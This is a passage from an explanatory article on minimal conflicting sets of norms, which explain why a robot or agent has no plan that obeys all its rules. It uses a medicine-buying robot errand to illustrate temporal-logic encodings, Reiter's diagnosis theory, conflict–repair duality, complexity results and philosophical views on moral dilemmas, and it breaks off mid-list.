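# Minimal conflicting sets of norms as explanations of why no compliant plan exists

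## Norms as specifications, and what it means that no plan satisfies them all

A minimal conflict is a set of norms, or rules of conduct, that a robot or software agent cannot all obey in its situation, although it could obey the rest if any one were dropped. Researchers in automated planning and robotics compute these sets so that a machine can explain why every course of action open to it breaks some rule. The method's account of rules comes from deontic logic, the study of obligation and permission, and its techniques come from solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together.

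Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, treat a norm as a judgment that some behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible, often only in a certain context. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) illustrates these types with an office worker, Andy, who must go to work each weekday, must not disclose confidential information to other companies, and may take a day off after asking in advance. If Andy must also share information about a joint project with a partner company, that obligation conflicts with the prohibition on disclosure. Nobody can violate a permission, but it can cancel an obligation. Any other norm is a requirement that a course of action either meets or violates.

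### The medicine errand

The following example adapts ShopWorld, a small simulated shop from Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*. An owner sends a robot to buy medicine and gives it five norms:

- N1: bring the medicine home.
- N2: never leave with unpaid goods.
- N3: never charge the owner's card without consent.
- N4: be home by six.
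- N5: keep the camera off in the shop.

At five o'clock the robot is in the shop, half an hour's walk from home, and it has no cash. It knows the owner's card number, but the owner has not consented to a charge and does not answer the phone. Only the service desk takes the card, and the wait there is forty minutes. The errand is a single trip that ends when the robot reaches home. The situation consists of these facts and how the shop responds to the robot's actions.

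| Plan | Norms violated |
|---|---|
| Go home without the medicine | N1 |
| Take the medicine without paying | N2 |
| Charge the card at the service desk and go home | N3, N4 |
| Queue at the desk, give up, arrive home late with nothing | N1, N4 |
| Take the medicine without paying, camera on | N2, N5 |

No plan outside the table satisfies all five norms either. Any plan either fails to get the medicine home, which violates N1, or gets it home unpaid, which violates N2, or gets it home paid. Without cash, the robot can only pay by card, which means making a charge without consent and arriving at ten past six. So every plan violates N1, or N2, or both N3 and N4. N5 doesn't contribute to the conflict, because the robot can keep its camera off whatever else it does. If the robot had cash, it could pay at the till in a few minutes with its camera off, walk home before six, and obey all five norms.

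The result depends heavily on small facts about the errand. If the errand allowed a second trip, the robot could go home empty-handed before six, then return to the shop and charge the card, violating only N3.

### Writing norms as formulas

A solver needs the norms as formulas. The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how facts change over a sequence of states. Carrying out a plan produces such a sequence, called a run, and each state in it settles which basic facts hold: whether the robot is at home, whether it has the medicine, and so on. LTL adds four operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

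- X φ ("next"): φ holds in the next state.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and in every later state.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or in some later state.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or in some later state, and φ holds in every state from now up to that one.

The first two norms of the errand become:

N1 = F (home ∧ medicine)

N2 = G ¬(outside ∧ medicine ∧ ¬paid)

A run satisfies N1 if it contains at least one state where the robot is at home with the medicine. It satisfies N2 if it contains no state where the robot is outside the shop with medicine it has not paid for. One such state is enough to violate N2, but a run violates N1 only if it is complete and the robot was never at home with the medicine.

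Expressing a deadline requires counting steps. In *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, Bauer and Haslum translate "within n steps" as a chain of alternatives in which the condition holds now, or at the next step (X), or at the one after that (XX), and so on up to n. If each step lasts ten minutes and the clock starts at five, N4 becomes home ∨ X home ∨ XX home and so on, up to six X's.

None of these formulas contains the word "ought". Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, also left it out of their norms for a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot: keep all rooms clean, avoid damage to yourself, let no human come to injury, do not talk to people while they are speaking. A norm is obligatory because it is on the list. They wanted to avoid normative explosion, a defect of standard deontic logic in which two conflicting obligations imply that everything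 is obligatory. If "ought" stays outside the formulas, a conflict means only that no run satisfies the whole list, and we can still check which norms a given run breaks. They also wanted norms that a robot could cite, because a robot responding to blame has to refer to the norms it acted on, and a learned reward function contains no separate norms to cite.

The standard definition of LTL assumes infinite runs, but plans end. Bauer and Haslum describe how planners commonly handle this by treating the last state as if it repeats forever, which fits the assumption that only the plan's actions change the world. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi instead define the operators directly on finite runs. The two approaches can differ over "next" in the final state, where the finite definition makes X φ false because there is no next state.

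The choice between endless and finite runs can create or remove a conflict. Suppose a patrol robot has two norms, "always eventually be at the shop" and "always eventually be at home". On an endless run, it can obey both by going back and forth. On a finite run, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, "always eventually φ" means only that φ holds in the last state, and the robot cannot be at both places in that state. The finite reading is natural for an errand that ends at the front door.

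A harder problem is that one sentence can have several faithful translations. N5 could be G (inShop → ¬camera), or it could be ¬camera U outside. The second formula also requires the robot to leave the shop at some point, which the owner never said. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such choices can matter. In its experiment, a simulated robot arm pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells, where the centre cell was off limits. That prohibition can apply to the cube's midpoint or to its whole footprint, and to the entire path or only to the places where the cube comes to rest. When the same 400 episodes of a law-following agent were scored under each reading, compliance with this one rule ranged from 65.5% to 97.8%. The experiment measured compliance rather than conflicts, but conflicts also depend on translation,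 because a solver finds them among formulas. An owner who rejects the translation of a norm therefore has good grounds to reject a conflict that depends on it.

The facts can be wrong too. In the same experiment, a duty to leave the centre cell took effect 129 times for the law-following agent, but in 68 of those cases the system had misjudged the cube's position and the cube was not in the cell. Likewise, a shopping robot that overlooked a banknote in its tray would report a conflict that did not exist.

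### What "no compliant plan" means

Whether a compliant plan exists depends on the situation as well as the norms, and a formula such as N1 contains nothing about queues or cash. De Giacomo and Vardi show how to describe the situation in the same language as the norms. For each action, they write one formula for its precondition (if the robot pays cash next, it has cash now) and one for its effects (once it has paid cash, the medicine is paid for). Another formula states that everything else stays unchanged, so walking home does not alter whether the robot has paid. One more requires exactly one action at each step, and another fixes the initial facts. Once the goal is added, a plan exists exactly when some run makes all the formulas true.

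Call the formulas for the situation D, and put the norms in the place of the goal. A compliant plan for the errand then exists exactly when

D ∧ N1 ∧ N2 ∧ N3 ∧ N4 ∧ N5

is satisfiable, that is, true on at least one run. In the errand no run makes it true. Change one initial fact in D, from no cash to cash, and a run appears.

Other definitions of conflict do not always agree with this one. *Sound Conflict Analysis for Timed Contract Automata* (2024) treats opposing norms on the same action as conflicting whenever both are in force. Under this definition, a requirement to perform an action between time 0 and time 10 conflicts with a ban on performing it between 0 and 5, even though the party can comply by waiting until after 5. Olson and colleagues compare what two norms prescribe, following a classification by the legal philosopher Alf Ross. Norms with opposed verdicts conflict directly if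 they concern the same behaviour, indirectly if one behaviour is a special case of the other, and by intersection if the behaviours merely overlap. On an ordinary reading of that test, N1 and N2 conflict by intersection, since one way to bring medicine home is to bring it home unpaid. Yet a robot with cash can obey both, and so can the robot without cash if it charges the card and gives up N3 and N4. In this situation, any two of the five norms can be obeyed together, and the smallest conflicting set has three. Checking pairs can give someone drafting rules early warning of trouble, but it does not explain why this robot had no compliant plan.

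### Three ways to end up without a compliant plan

Some norms contradict each other in any environment. In *Unsynthesizable Cores*, Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014) give the example of a robot told to start in the kitchen and to avoid the kitchen. These norms conflict whatever the floor plan, so they are unsatisfiable even without D.

Conditional rules blur this category a little. Suppose the shop requires robots to keep their cameras on inside, while N5 requires the camera off. These rules are consistent only because a robot can obey both by never going in. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which presents a tool for checking rules of the form "when this happens, do that", describes such a rule as being in vacuous conflict, meaning that triggering it in any situation leads to a violation.

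Other norms conflict only under particular facts, as in the medicine errand. Its five norms are all reasonable, and on most days the robot could obey them all. The literature on "when" rules calls this a situational conflict. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) describes a situation as the events up to the moment that triggers the rule, and a conflict as situational if some feasible situation makes a violation inevitable, whatever the system does afterwards.

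In the third kind of failure, a compliant run exists but the robot cannot guarantee it. Raman and Kress-Gazit consider a robot with two instructions, "follow me" and "avoid the kitchen". The robot can obey both if the person stays out of the kitchen, but if the person walks in, it must either stop following or go in as well. Such a specification is satisfiable but unrealizable, because the environment (here, the person) can force a violation. They illustrate the difference between unsatisfiable and unrealizable tasks with a patrol robot. Its task is unsatisfiable if the rooms on its route do not connect, and unrealizable if they connect through a door that somebody else can close.

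The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Someone has to rewrite contradictory norms, but a clash that depends on the facts may be resolved by changing the facts, for example by putting some cash in the robot's tray. For the robot with the two instructions, the person could promise to stay out of the kitchen, and the robot would then plan on the assumption that they will.

### What the owner wants to know

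Suppose the robot comes home with nothing and reports that every option broke a rule. If the owner asks "why?", they may want to know why some violation was unavoidable, or why the robot chose this one, leaving the medicine behind when it could have charged the card. The two questions need different answers.

The reason no plan satisfies every norm depends only on the norms and the situation. A robot that stole the medicine and a robot that came home without it should therefore give the owner the same explanation of why they could not comply fully. Explaining why a robot broke one norm rather than another requires a ranking of the norms, but not an account of why it had to break one. Kasenberg and Scheutz encountered the need for a ranking as a technical problem. If a planner maximises the probability of obeying every norm, all policies tie when that probability is zero, so they broke the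 tie by giving each norm a weight.

Research on explaining plans makes much the same distinction. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) treats answering "Why A rather than B?" and explaining why no plan exists as separate directions of work. In *Why Couldn't You do that?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) observed that most earlier work had addressed only why a planner chose a given plan or action. In their example, a passenger requests one taxi for herself and three friends, the booking service replies that this is impossible and offers two, and she wants to know why one will not do. On their analysis, people ask this either because they lack some knowledge about the task or because they cannot work through the consequences of what they know. The owner of the shopping robot could be in either position. The owner may have forgotten that the robot had no cash, in which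 case a reminder is enough. Or the owner may know every fact and every norm but not have seen that they together leave no compliant plan, in which case it would help to point out which of them are responsible.

A bare proof that no plan exists doesn't help either owner much. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) calls formal certificates of unsolvability "not very satisfying as explanations" and points to work on "excuses", changes to the task under which a plan would exist. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) likewise includes a separate question for unsolvable tasks, "How can I make the task solvable?". For the errand, cash would have made a compliant plan possible, but consent to the card charge would not have, because the robot would still have come home late.

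In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who had watched short videos or read brief reports of household robots at work. The participants also rated how important it was to get an answer. They gave the highest ratings to questions about how the robot would cope with hypothetical difficulties and how it makes sure that it acts correctly, while why-questions had the second-lowest average among twelve categories. Most of those robots were doing ordinary chores, and none had announced that every option broke a rule, so the low rating may not hold for an owner who is waiting for medicine. The high rating for hypothetical questions suggests that an owner might prefer to ask before the errand what the robot would do if it had no cash. The same formulas would supply the answer, with the lack of cash assumed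 in advance.

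## What theory establishes about minimal conflicts and minimal repairs

When a robot has no compliant plan, its owner could ask for a list of the norms that clash or a list of the norms to give up so that the robot can obey the rest. For the medicine errand, both lists are short enough to work out by hand. Each list completely determines the other. This result began as a theorem about faulty circuits, and much of the software that finds conflicts among formulas depends on it.

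### Conflicts and repairs in a fixed situation

As before, D is the set of formulas that describe the situation. A group of norms is satisfiable if at least one run makes D and every norm in the group true. Every such test includes all of D, and only norms may be left out. In solver terminology, the formulas in D are hard constraints and the norms are soft ones. D must be satisfiable on its own, because a description that put the robot in the shop and at home at the same moment would rule out every run, whatever the norms.

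Five definitions rest on this test:

- An unsatisfiable core is any unsatisfiable group of norms, including groups with members that play no part in the clash.
- A minimal conflict is an unsatisfiable core that becomes satisfiable when any one norm leaves it.
- A smallest conflict is a minimal conflict with as few members as any.
- A maximal satisfiable subset is a satisfiable group that becomes unsatisfiable when any other norm joins it.
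- A minimal correction set is a group whose removal makes the remaining norms satisfiable, when removing only part of it would not.

The errand's five norms have 32 subsets. Six are unsatisfiable cores, which contain N1 (bring the medicine home), N2 (never leave with unpaid goods) and at least one of N3 (no charge without consent) and N4 (home by six), with or without N5 (camera off). The only minimal cores are {N1, N2, N3} and {N1, N2, N4}. There are three maximal satisfiable subsets. The robot can obey everything but N1 by going home empty-handed, everything but N2 by taking the medicine without paying, and everything but N3 and N4 by charging the card. The norms left out in each case form a minimal correction set, so the minimal correction sets are {N1}, {N2} and {N3, N4}.

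Both of the errand's minimal conflicts have three members, so both are also smallest conflicts. But a minimal conflict need not be a smallest one, a difference that Liffiton, Previti and colleagues (2015) stress in *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration*. Suppose somebody else in the household adds N6, "bring nothing home from the shop". Then {N1, N6} is the only smallest conflict, but the two groups of three are still minimal, because removing any one member from either group makes it satisfiable. An owner who saw only the smallest conflict might withdraw N6 and find that the robot still had no compliant plan.

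These definitions rely on monotonicity. A run that satisfies a set of norms also satisfies every subset, so removing a norm never creates a conflict and adding a norm never resolves an existing one. A test of minimality therefore only has to remove members one at a time. Norms that can cancel each other, such as a permission that lifts a prohibition, may not be monotonic and may need other definitions.

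### Reiter's theory of faulty devices

In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) asked which components of a device might be broken when an observation contradicts the device's description. One example is a full adder, a circuit of five gates that adds three binary digits. The inputs 1, 0 and 1 total two, so the circuit should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1, but the faulty adder outputs a sum digit of 1 and a carry digit of 0.

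If the two "exclusive or" gates, X1 and X2, both worked, the sum digit would be 0. It is 1, so at least one of them is broken, and {X1, X2} is a conflict. The wrong carry digit gives a second conflict, {X1, A2, O1}, where A2 is an "and" gate and O1 is an "or" gate. Reiter defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of components whose failure would make the description consistent with the observation. The adder has three diagnoses: X1 alone, X2 with A2, and X2 with O1. Each diagnosis shares at least one component with each conflict.

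A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. It is minimal if removing any member stops it from being a hitting set. Reiter's main theorem is that the diagnoses of a device are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its conflicts. Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams independently proposed the same characterisation.

This becomes a theorem about norms if we read "this component works" as "the run obeys this norm" and let D replace the device's description and the observation. Diagnoses then become minimal correction sets. The theorem still holds because Reiter requires only that every sentence of the logic be either true or false and that "and", "or" and "not" have their usual meanings. He mentions temporal logic as a natural choice for hardware that changes over time.

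The two problems differ in that some of the adder's gates are broken, and Reiter examines how further measurements help an engineer find out which. The robot's three correction sets, however, are all valid options, and no measurement in the shop would show that one is right.

### Why each list determines the other

Reiter's theorem derives repairs from conflicts, and the reverse is also possible because the minimal conflicts are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal correction sets. Liffiton and Sakallah state both directions in *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints*. They argue informally for the first, remark that the second is less intuitive, and refer to other work for a formal proof. Both directions follow from monotonicity in a few steps, in which "correction set" means any group of norms whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, minimal or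 not.

1. Every unsatisfiable core contains a minimal conflict. To find one, keep removing norms as long as the remaining group is unsatisfiable. The process has to stop, since there are finitely many norms and D alone is satisfiable, and where it stops is a minimal conflict. By the same reasoning, every correction set contains a minimal one.
2. A group C is a correction set exactly when it hits every minimal conflict. If C misses one, that whole conflict is still there after the removal of C, so the remaining norms are unsatisfiable. If C hits them all, the remaining norms contain no minimal conflict, and by step 1 they are satisfiable.
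3. The correction sets are therefore the same groups as the hitting sets of the minimal conflicts. Two identical families have identical minimal members, which proves the first half.
4. A group S is unsatisfiable exactly when it hits every minimal correction set. If S misses one, then S lies within the norms that remain after its removal. Those norms are satisfiable together, so S is satisfiable as well. Conversely, if S is satisfiable, the norms outside S form a correction set. By step 1 that set contains a minimal one, and S misses it.
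5. The unsatisfiable groups are therefore the same as the hitting sets of the minimal correction sets. Taking the minimal members of each family proves the second half.

It follows that a norm belongs to some minimal conflict if and only if it belongs to some minimal correction set. Each element of a minimal hitting set must belong to at least one of the sets it hits, since otherwise it could be removed. N5 is in none of the errand's minimal correction sets, so it is in none of the errand's minimal conflicts.

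Reiter's algorithm for computing diagnoses contained a mistake, which Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson (1989) corrected in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*. The algorithm builds a search tree and closes a branch that would lead to the same answer as another branch, but it may later delete that other branch too and so lose the answer. For the collection {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d}, {b}, it can miss the minimal hitting set {a, b}. This happens only when the solver returns conflicts that are not minimal, such as {a, b} when {b} is also a conflict. The corrected algorithm allows a node to have more than one parent, and Reiter's theorem is unchanged.

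### Working out the errand

The five plans considered for the errand violate {N1}, {N2}, {N3, N4}, {N1, N4} and {N2, N5}. Each of these sets is a correction set, because the plan that violates it satisfies all the other norms. The last two are not minimal, because they contain the smaller correction sets {N1} and {N2}. The errand has no other minimal correction sets, because every plan violates N1, or N2, or both N3 and N4.

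Liffiton and Sakallah show how to turn such a list into conflicts by a calculation that resembles multiplying out brackets. Let each symbol now mean "include this norm". A conflict must include at least one norm from each correction set, so it must satisfy

N1 ∧ N2 ∧ (N3 ∨ N4) = (N1 ∧ N2 ∧ N3) ∨ (N1 ∧ N2 ∧ N4)

The right-hand side lists the two minimal conflicts. The reverse calculation starts from them:

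(N1 ∨ N2 ∨ N3) ∧ (N1 ∨ N2 ∨ N4) = N1 ∨ N2 ∨ (N3 ∧ N4)

Multiplying out the left-hand side gives nine combinations. Taking N1 from both brackets gives just N1, and taking N2 from both gives just N2. Taking N3 from the first and N4 from the second gives the pair N3 and N4. The other six combinations each contain N1 or N2 with a redundant second norm, so they drop out.

Once a solver has found the complete list of either minimal conflicts or minimal repairs, combining the formulas' labels is enough to produce the other list, without examining the formulas. Liffiton and Sakallah start with the repairs (correction sets) because satisfiable groups of formulas are easier to find in practice than unsatisfiable ones.

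### Why one conflict can mislead

Suppose the robot reports only the conflict {N1, N2, N3}, meaning that it cannot bring the medicine home, pay for it and also avoid charging the card without consent. The owner consents at once, so the robot can now pay by card without violating N3. But the conflict {N1, N2, N4} remains, because the robot would still be late if it paid by card. There is still no compliant plan, even though the owner resolved the only conflict the robot reported.

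Reporting only the second conflict would fail in the same way, because the owner would extend the deadline and the robot would still lack consent. Liffiton and Sakallah compare reporting a single conflict to explaining why a sieve does not hold water by pointing to one of its holes.

Whether seeing only one conflict misleads the owner depends on how the owner responds. If the owner gives up on the medicine, both conflicts disappear, because both contain N1. In general, a norm belongs to every minimal conflict exactly when it forms a correction set by itself. This is true of N1 and N2 but not N3, so an explanation could show one conflict and mark the norms that would allow a compliant plan if dropped alone. The owner would then know that consent alone is not enough. If the explanation showed both conflicts, the owner could also see that consent and a later deadline would together allow a compliant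 plan.

### Which facts may enter the conflict

Neither conflict mentions the lack of cash, though many owners would want to hear about it first. "No cash" is one of the hard constraints in D, and a formula in D cannot appear in a conflict. If it is moved to the soft constraints, a group that omits it leaves open whether the robot has cash, so runs with cash in its tray become possible. Since cash alone would allow a compliant plan, {no cash} becomes a fourth minimal correction set. Every minimal conflict must contain a member of each minimal correction set, so "no cash" now appears in both conflicts.

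The same method works for other facts and for norms that the owner refuses to give up. The table shows five choices. "No consent" means that the owner has not agreed to a charge, and "long wait" refers to the forty minutes at the desk.

| What the solver may remove | Minimal conflicts | Minimal correction sets |
|---|---|---|
| The five norms | {N1, N2, N3}, {N1, N2, N4} | {N1}, {N2}, {N3, N4} |
| The norms except N2 | {N1, N3}, {N1, N4} | {N1}, {N3, N4} |
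| The norms and "no cash" | {N1, N2, N3, no cash}, {N1, N2, N4, no cash} | {N1}, {N2}, {no cash}, {N3, N4} |
| The norms and all three facts | {N1, N2, N3, no cash, no consent}, {N1, N2, N4, no cash, long wait} | {N1}, {N2}, {no cash}, {N3, N4}, {N3, long wait}, {N4, no consent}, {no consent, long wait} |
| The three facts only | {no cash, no consent}, {no cash, long wait} | {no cash}, {no consent, long wait} |

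All five rows describe the same errand. The second row suits an owner who will not consider theft. Fixing N2 rules out {N2} as a repair and also removes N2 from the conflicts, although N2 helps to rule out a compliant plan just as much as before. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh, 2021) gives the general rule that making some constraints hard leaves a subset of the original correction sets, and that the minimal hitting sets of that subset are parts of the original conflicts. The resulting explanations are shorter, but the listener has to supply the fixed norms they omit.

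The fourth row gives the fullest account. Each of its conflicts reads almost like an argument. For example, the medicine must come home, the robot must pay for it, there is no cash, the card needs consent, and there is no consent. The conflicts would keep growing if more facts became removable. The half-hour walk would join the second conflict, and eventually so would the rule that walking home does not change whether the robot has paid. A solver that could drop such rules would propose repairs that nobody could carry out. It is more sensible to make removable only the facts that someone could change or might not know.

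Vasileiou and colleagues choose what to include in an explanation according to what the listener already knows. They use one set of formulas for the agent and another for the listener. When a conclusion follows from the agent's set but not from the listener's, their algorithm looks for the fewest formulas the listener would have to add to reach it. Suppose the conclusion is that every run breaks at least one of the five norms. An owner who knows about the queue, the walk and the missing consent, but assumes that the robot has cash, would need to add only that it has none. For an owner who already knows every fact, the conflicts in the fourth row are more useful.

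Whoever writes the formulas also limits what an explanation can mention. Reiter acknowledges this for circuits. His theory requires a list, fixed in advance, of the components that might fail, so it cannot diagnose a bridge fault (an accidental connection between two wires), in which no listed component is at fault. Similarly, if the description of the errand assumes a single trip without listing that assumption as removable, no conflict will show that a second trip would have met the deadline.

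New facts can change the lists too. If the robot learned that the service desk had closed, it could no longer pay by card. {N3, N4} would no longer be a repair, and of the two minimal conflicts only {N1, N2} would remain. In one of Reiter's examples, a device has four diagnoses, each with one or two components, and an unexpected measurement replaces them all with four new diagnoses of three components each. An explanation therefore depends on the facts available when the robot computed it.

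### Violating as little as possible

When a robot has no compliant plan, the norms it violates form a correction set, whatever it does. The set is minimal if no other plan violates only some of these norms and obeys all the others. Roboticists use the term minimum-violation planning for finding a plan that violates no more than it must, and Tumova and colleagues worked on it in 2013.

"As little as possible" has several readings, which select correction sets differently. If the robot minimises the number of violated norms, it will choose {N1} or {N2} and never charge the card. This is an instance of MaxSAT, the standard optimisation problem of finding an assignment that satisfies as many soft constraints as possible. Vasileiou and colleagues note that the constraints a MaxSAT solution leaves unsatisfied form a smallest correction set. If the robot instead gives each norm a weight and minimises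 the total weight of the norms it violates, it will charge the card whenever N3 and N4 together weigh less than N1 and less than N2. Every minimal correction set is the best choice under some weights. If its members have very low weights and all other norms have high ones, any other correction set includes a high-weight norm and so has a greater total weight. The choice between taking the medicine without paying and going home without it therefore depends entirely on the weights.

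A minimal conflict explains why every plan violates some norm, and a correction set lists the norms that the chosen plan violates. For each norm in a minimal correction set, some minimal conflict contains that norm and no other member of the set, since otherwise the norm could be removed from the set. When the robot charges the card, it can therefore justify each violation separately. It violated N3 because {N1, N2, N3} is a minimal conflict and it obeyed N1 and N2, and it violated N4 because {N1, N2, N4} is a minimal conflict and it obeyed the same two norms.

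Wasteful plans fail this test. The robot violates N1 and N4 if it queues at the desk, gives up and arrives home late with nothing. The only minimal conflict that contains N4 also contains N1, which the robot has already violated, so no conflict explains why it is late. An owner with the full list of minimal conflicts could tell an unavoidable violation from a careless one.

### How many conflicts there can be

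The errand has two minimal conflicts, but larger sets of norms can have far too many to display. No minimal conflict contains another, since the larger one would then not be minimal. A theorem that Emanuel Sperner published in 1928 gives the resulting limit. Among n norms there are at most

n! / (⌊n/2⌋! · ⌈n/2⌉!)

minimal conflicts, where the brackets mean rounding n/2 down and up. This is the number of ways to choose half of the norms. To see why, consider all n! orders in which someone could list the norms. A conflict with k members fills the first k places in k!(n − k)! of these orders. No order can begin with two different minimal conflicts, because one would then contain the other. Each conflict thus has its own share of the orders, and the share is smallest when k is about half of n. Dividing n! by that smallest share gives the limit.

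Five norms can have at most 10 minimal conflicts, and twenty can have at most 184,756. A robot with twenty one-hour chores and nine hours to do them reaches the limit for twenty, because any ten of the chores form a minimal conflict. Naming one group of ten would be a poor explanation, because it would suggest that those chores were special. It would be much better to say that twenty hours of work will not fit into nine, but that statement describes all the conflicts at once and is not itself a minimal conflict. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (Kabir and Meel, 2025) cites Sperner's theorem as the reason complete enumeration is intractable in theory, and describes programs that find as many minimal conflicts as they can within a time limit.

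A problem can have many minimal conflicts but few minimal correction sets, or the reverse. Liffiton, Mneimneh and colleagues (2008) construct an example of each in *A Branch and Bound Algorithm for Extracting Smallest Minimal Unsatisfiable Subformulas*. In the first, a contradiction depends on a chain of n links, each of which can run through either of two routes. This takes 4n + 1 constraints and produces 2ⁿ minimal conflicts, one for each choice of routes, so ten links give 41 constraints and 1,024 minimal conflicts. By duality, there are only 41 minimal correction sets, because a repair must remove either the starting point or one constraint from each route of a single link. In the second example, the conflicts share no members. Ten unrelated pairs of clashing norms, for instance, make ten minimal conflicts but 1,024 minimal correction sets, since a repair must drop one norm from each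 pair. The correction sets would be the better list to give a reader in the first case, and the conflicts in the second.

### How hard conflicts are to recognise and find

The exact complexity of several of these tasks is known for propositional logic, in which every variable is either true or false. Checking that {N1, N2, N3} is a minimal conflict takes one test to confirm that the whole group is unsatisfiable and three to confirm that each pair is satisfiable. Liffiton and colleagues report a 1988 result by Papadimitriou and Wolfe that this kind of check is Dᴾ-complete, which means it is as hard, in the worst case, as deciding for two formulas whether the first is satisfiable and the second is not. A run that obeys a group of norms is a short certificate that the group is satisfiable, but no equally short certificate is known for unsatisfiable groups in general.

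Finding one minimal conflict takes only one solver call per norm. The procedure starts with all the norms, tries removing each in turn, and puts a norm back if removing it makes the rest satisfiable. The order of removal can determine which conflict the procedure finds, and therefore which explanation an owner receives. In the errand, trying N3 before N4 yields {N1, N2, N4}, and trying N4 first yields {N1, N2, N3}.

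A smallest conflict is harder to find. Liberatore's *Redundancy in Logic I* studies irredundant subsets that are equivalent to the whole set of clauses. For an unsatisfiable set, these are exactly the minimal conflicts. Deciding whether there is a minimal conflict with at most k members is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The question has two layers because it asks whether there is a group of at most k norms such that every run breaks at least one of them. Computer scientists generally believe that such questions are harder than ordinary satisfiability. The corresponding question about repairs has a single layer, since it asks only for a group of at most k norms to drop and a run that obeys the rest. So it can be easier for a robot to find a smallest set of norms to give up than a smallest set of norms that conflict.

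Liberatore also finds that deciding whether a norm is in every minimal conflict takes one satisfiability test, while deciding whether it is in at least one is again Σ₂ᵖ-complete. To learn whether N1 is in every minimal conflict, a solver removes N1 and checks whether the other norms are satisfiable. Showing that N5 is in no minimal conflict is therefore harder, in general, than showing that N1 is in all of them.

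These are worst-case results, and with five norms a solver can simply test all 32 groups. The results apply directly to errands with a fixed maximum number of steps, which a program can translate into propositional logic with one variable for each action and each fact at each step. In *Evaluation of Domain Agnostic Approaches for MUS Enumeration*, Bendík and Černá include requirements in linear temporal logic among the uses of general-purpose conflict finders. The definitions and the duality also hold for these requirements, but each satisfiability test must consider whole runs of unlimited length, so the time it takes depends on the methods available for temporal formulas.

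## How exceptions, priorities and moral dilemmas change what a conflict is

In 1980, the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that a moral dilemma, in which a person ought to do each of two things and cannot do both, does not prove that the person's rules contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* quotes her proposal to call a set of rules consistent "if there is some possible world in which they are all obeyable", whatever circumstances arise in that world. A dilemma shows only that the rules cannot all be obeyed in every circumstance that arises in the actual world. By the same reasoning, a minimal conflict does not prove that the shopping robot's five norms contradict each other.

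In the errand example, Marcus lets the situation D vary. The five norms pass her test because a robot with cash can obey them all, so a conflict that depends on the facts in D does not show that the norms are inconsistent. To show that, a solver would have to find a conflict without using any of those facts, as it could for the robot told both to start in the kitchen and to avoid it.

Marcus's test is easy to pass, though. Taken literally, a shop's "camera on" rule and the owner's "camera off" rule are consistent, because nobody could break either in a world without shops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the more practical case of a defence attorney who must keep a client's confidences but must also inform the court if the client commits perjury. These duties pass the test because an attorney could meet both in a world where clients never lie under oath, but that doesn't help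 an attorney whose client has just done so. A code can also include a second-order principle that people should avoid situations in which its rules conflict, which Greenspan (1983) discusses in connection with Marcus. For the errand, that would mean checking the robot's cash tray before it leaves.

### Real dilemmas or competing duties

Marcus held that moral dilemmas are real. In Greenspan's example, a doctor with two patients in equal need ought to save each but cannot save both. The main alternative comes from W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that any moral rule can give way in particular circumstances. On this view, the rules create prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them, and a person's real duty is what remains after weighing them. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) similarly holds that people can in principle judge how relevant and how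 strong each norm is in context and arrive at one "ought", although psychological studies suggest that they often fail to.

Ties between duties are difficult for Ross's view. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. The same rule protects both children, and a rule cannot override itself. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, answers that when neither duty outweighs the other, the only real obligation is the disjunctive one to satisfy either duty.

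Suppose the errand's norms are duties. If Marcus is right, the robot ought to do all three things in the minimal conflict {N1, N2, N3}, and it does wrong whichever one it gives up. If Ross is right, at least one of the three is not a real duty this afternoon, but the conflict doesn't show which. If nothing breaks the tie, Brink would say that the robot's duty is only to choose among the options. The solver's calculation is the same on all three views, so it cannot settle the dispute.

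All of them can use the list of violated norms. Ross thought that someone who breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need does the right thing, but should still make it up to the person they promised. Similarly, a robot that took the medicine without paying would owe the shop an explanation, and one that charged the card would owe the owner an explanation.

Sophie's case also shows that the minimal conflict depends on how norms are divided into formulas. If "keep both children alive" is a single formula, it forms a minimal conflict by itself, because the situation alone rules it out. If each child has a separate norm, the conflict has two members, and a reader can see that Sophie could have obeyed either one. Solvers treat each norm as a unit, so a rule that protects several people needs a separate copy for each person.

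### Contradictory oughts

Standard deontic logic rules out dilemmas by assumption. It writes O p for "it ought to be that p", and one of its axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* lists as "No Conflicts", is

O p → ¬O ¬p

Without this axiom, "ought p" and "ought not p" do not contradict each other. The contradictory of "ought p" is "it is not the case that ought p". With the axiom, even a plain description of the errand leads to a contradiction:

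1. The robot ought to bring the medicine home.
2. It ought to leave with no unpaid goods and make no charge without consent (N2 and N3 together).
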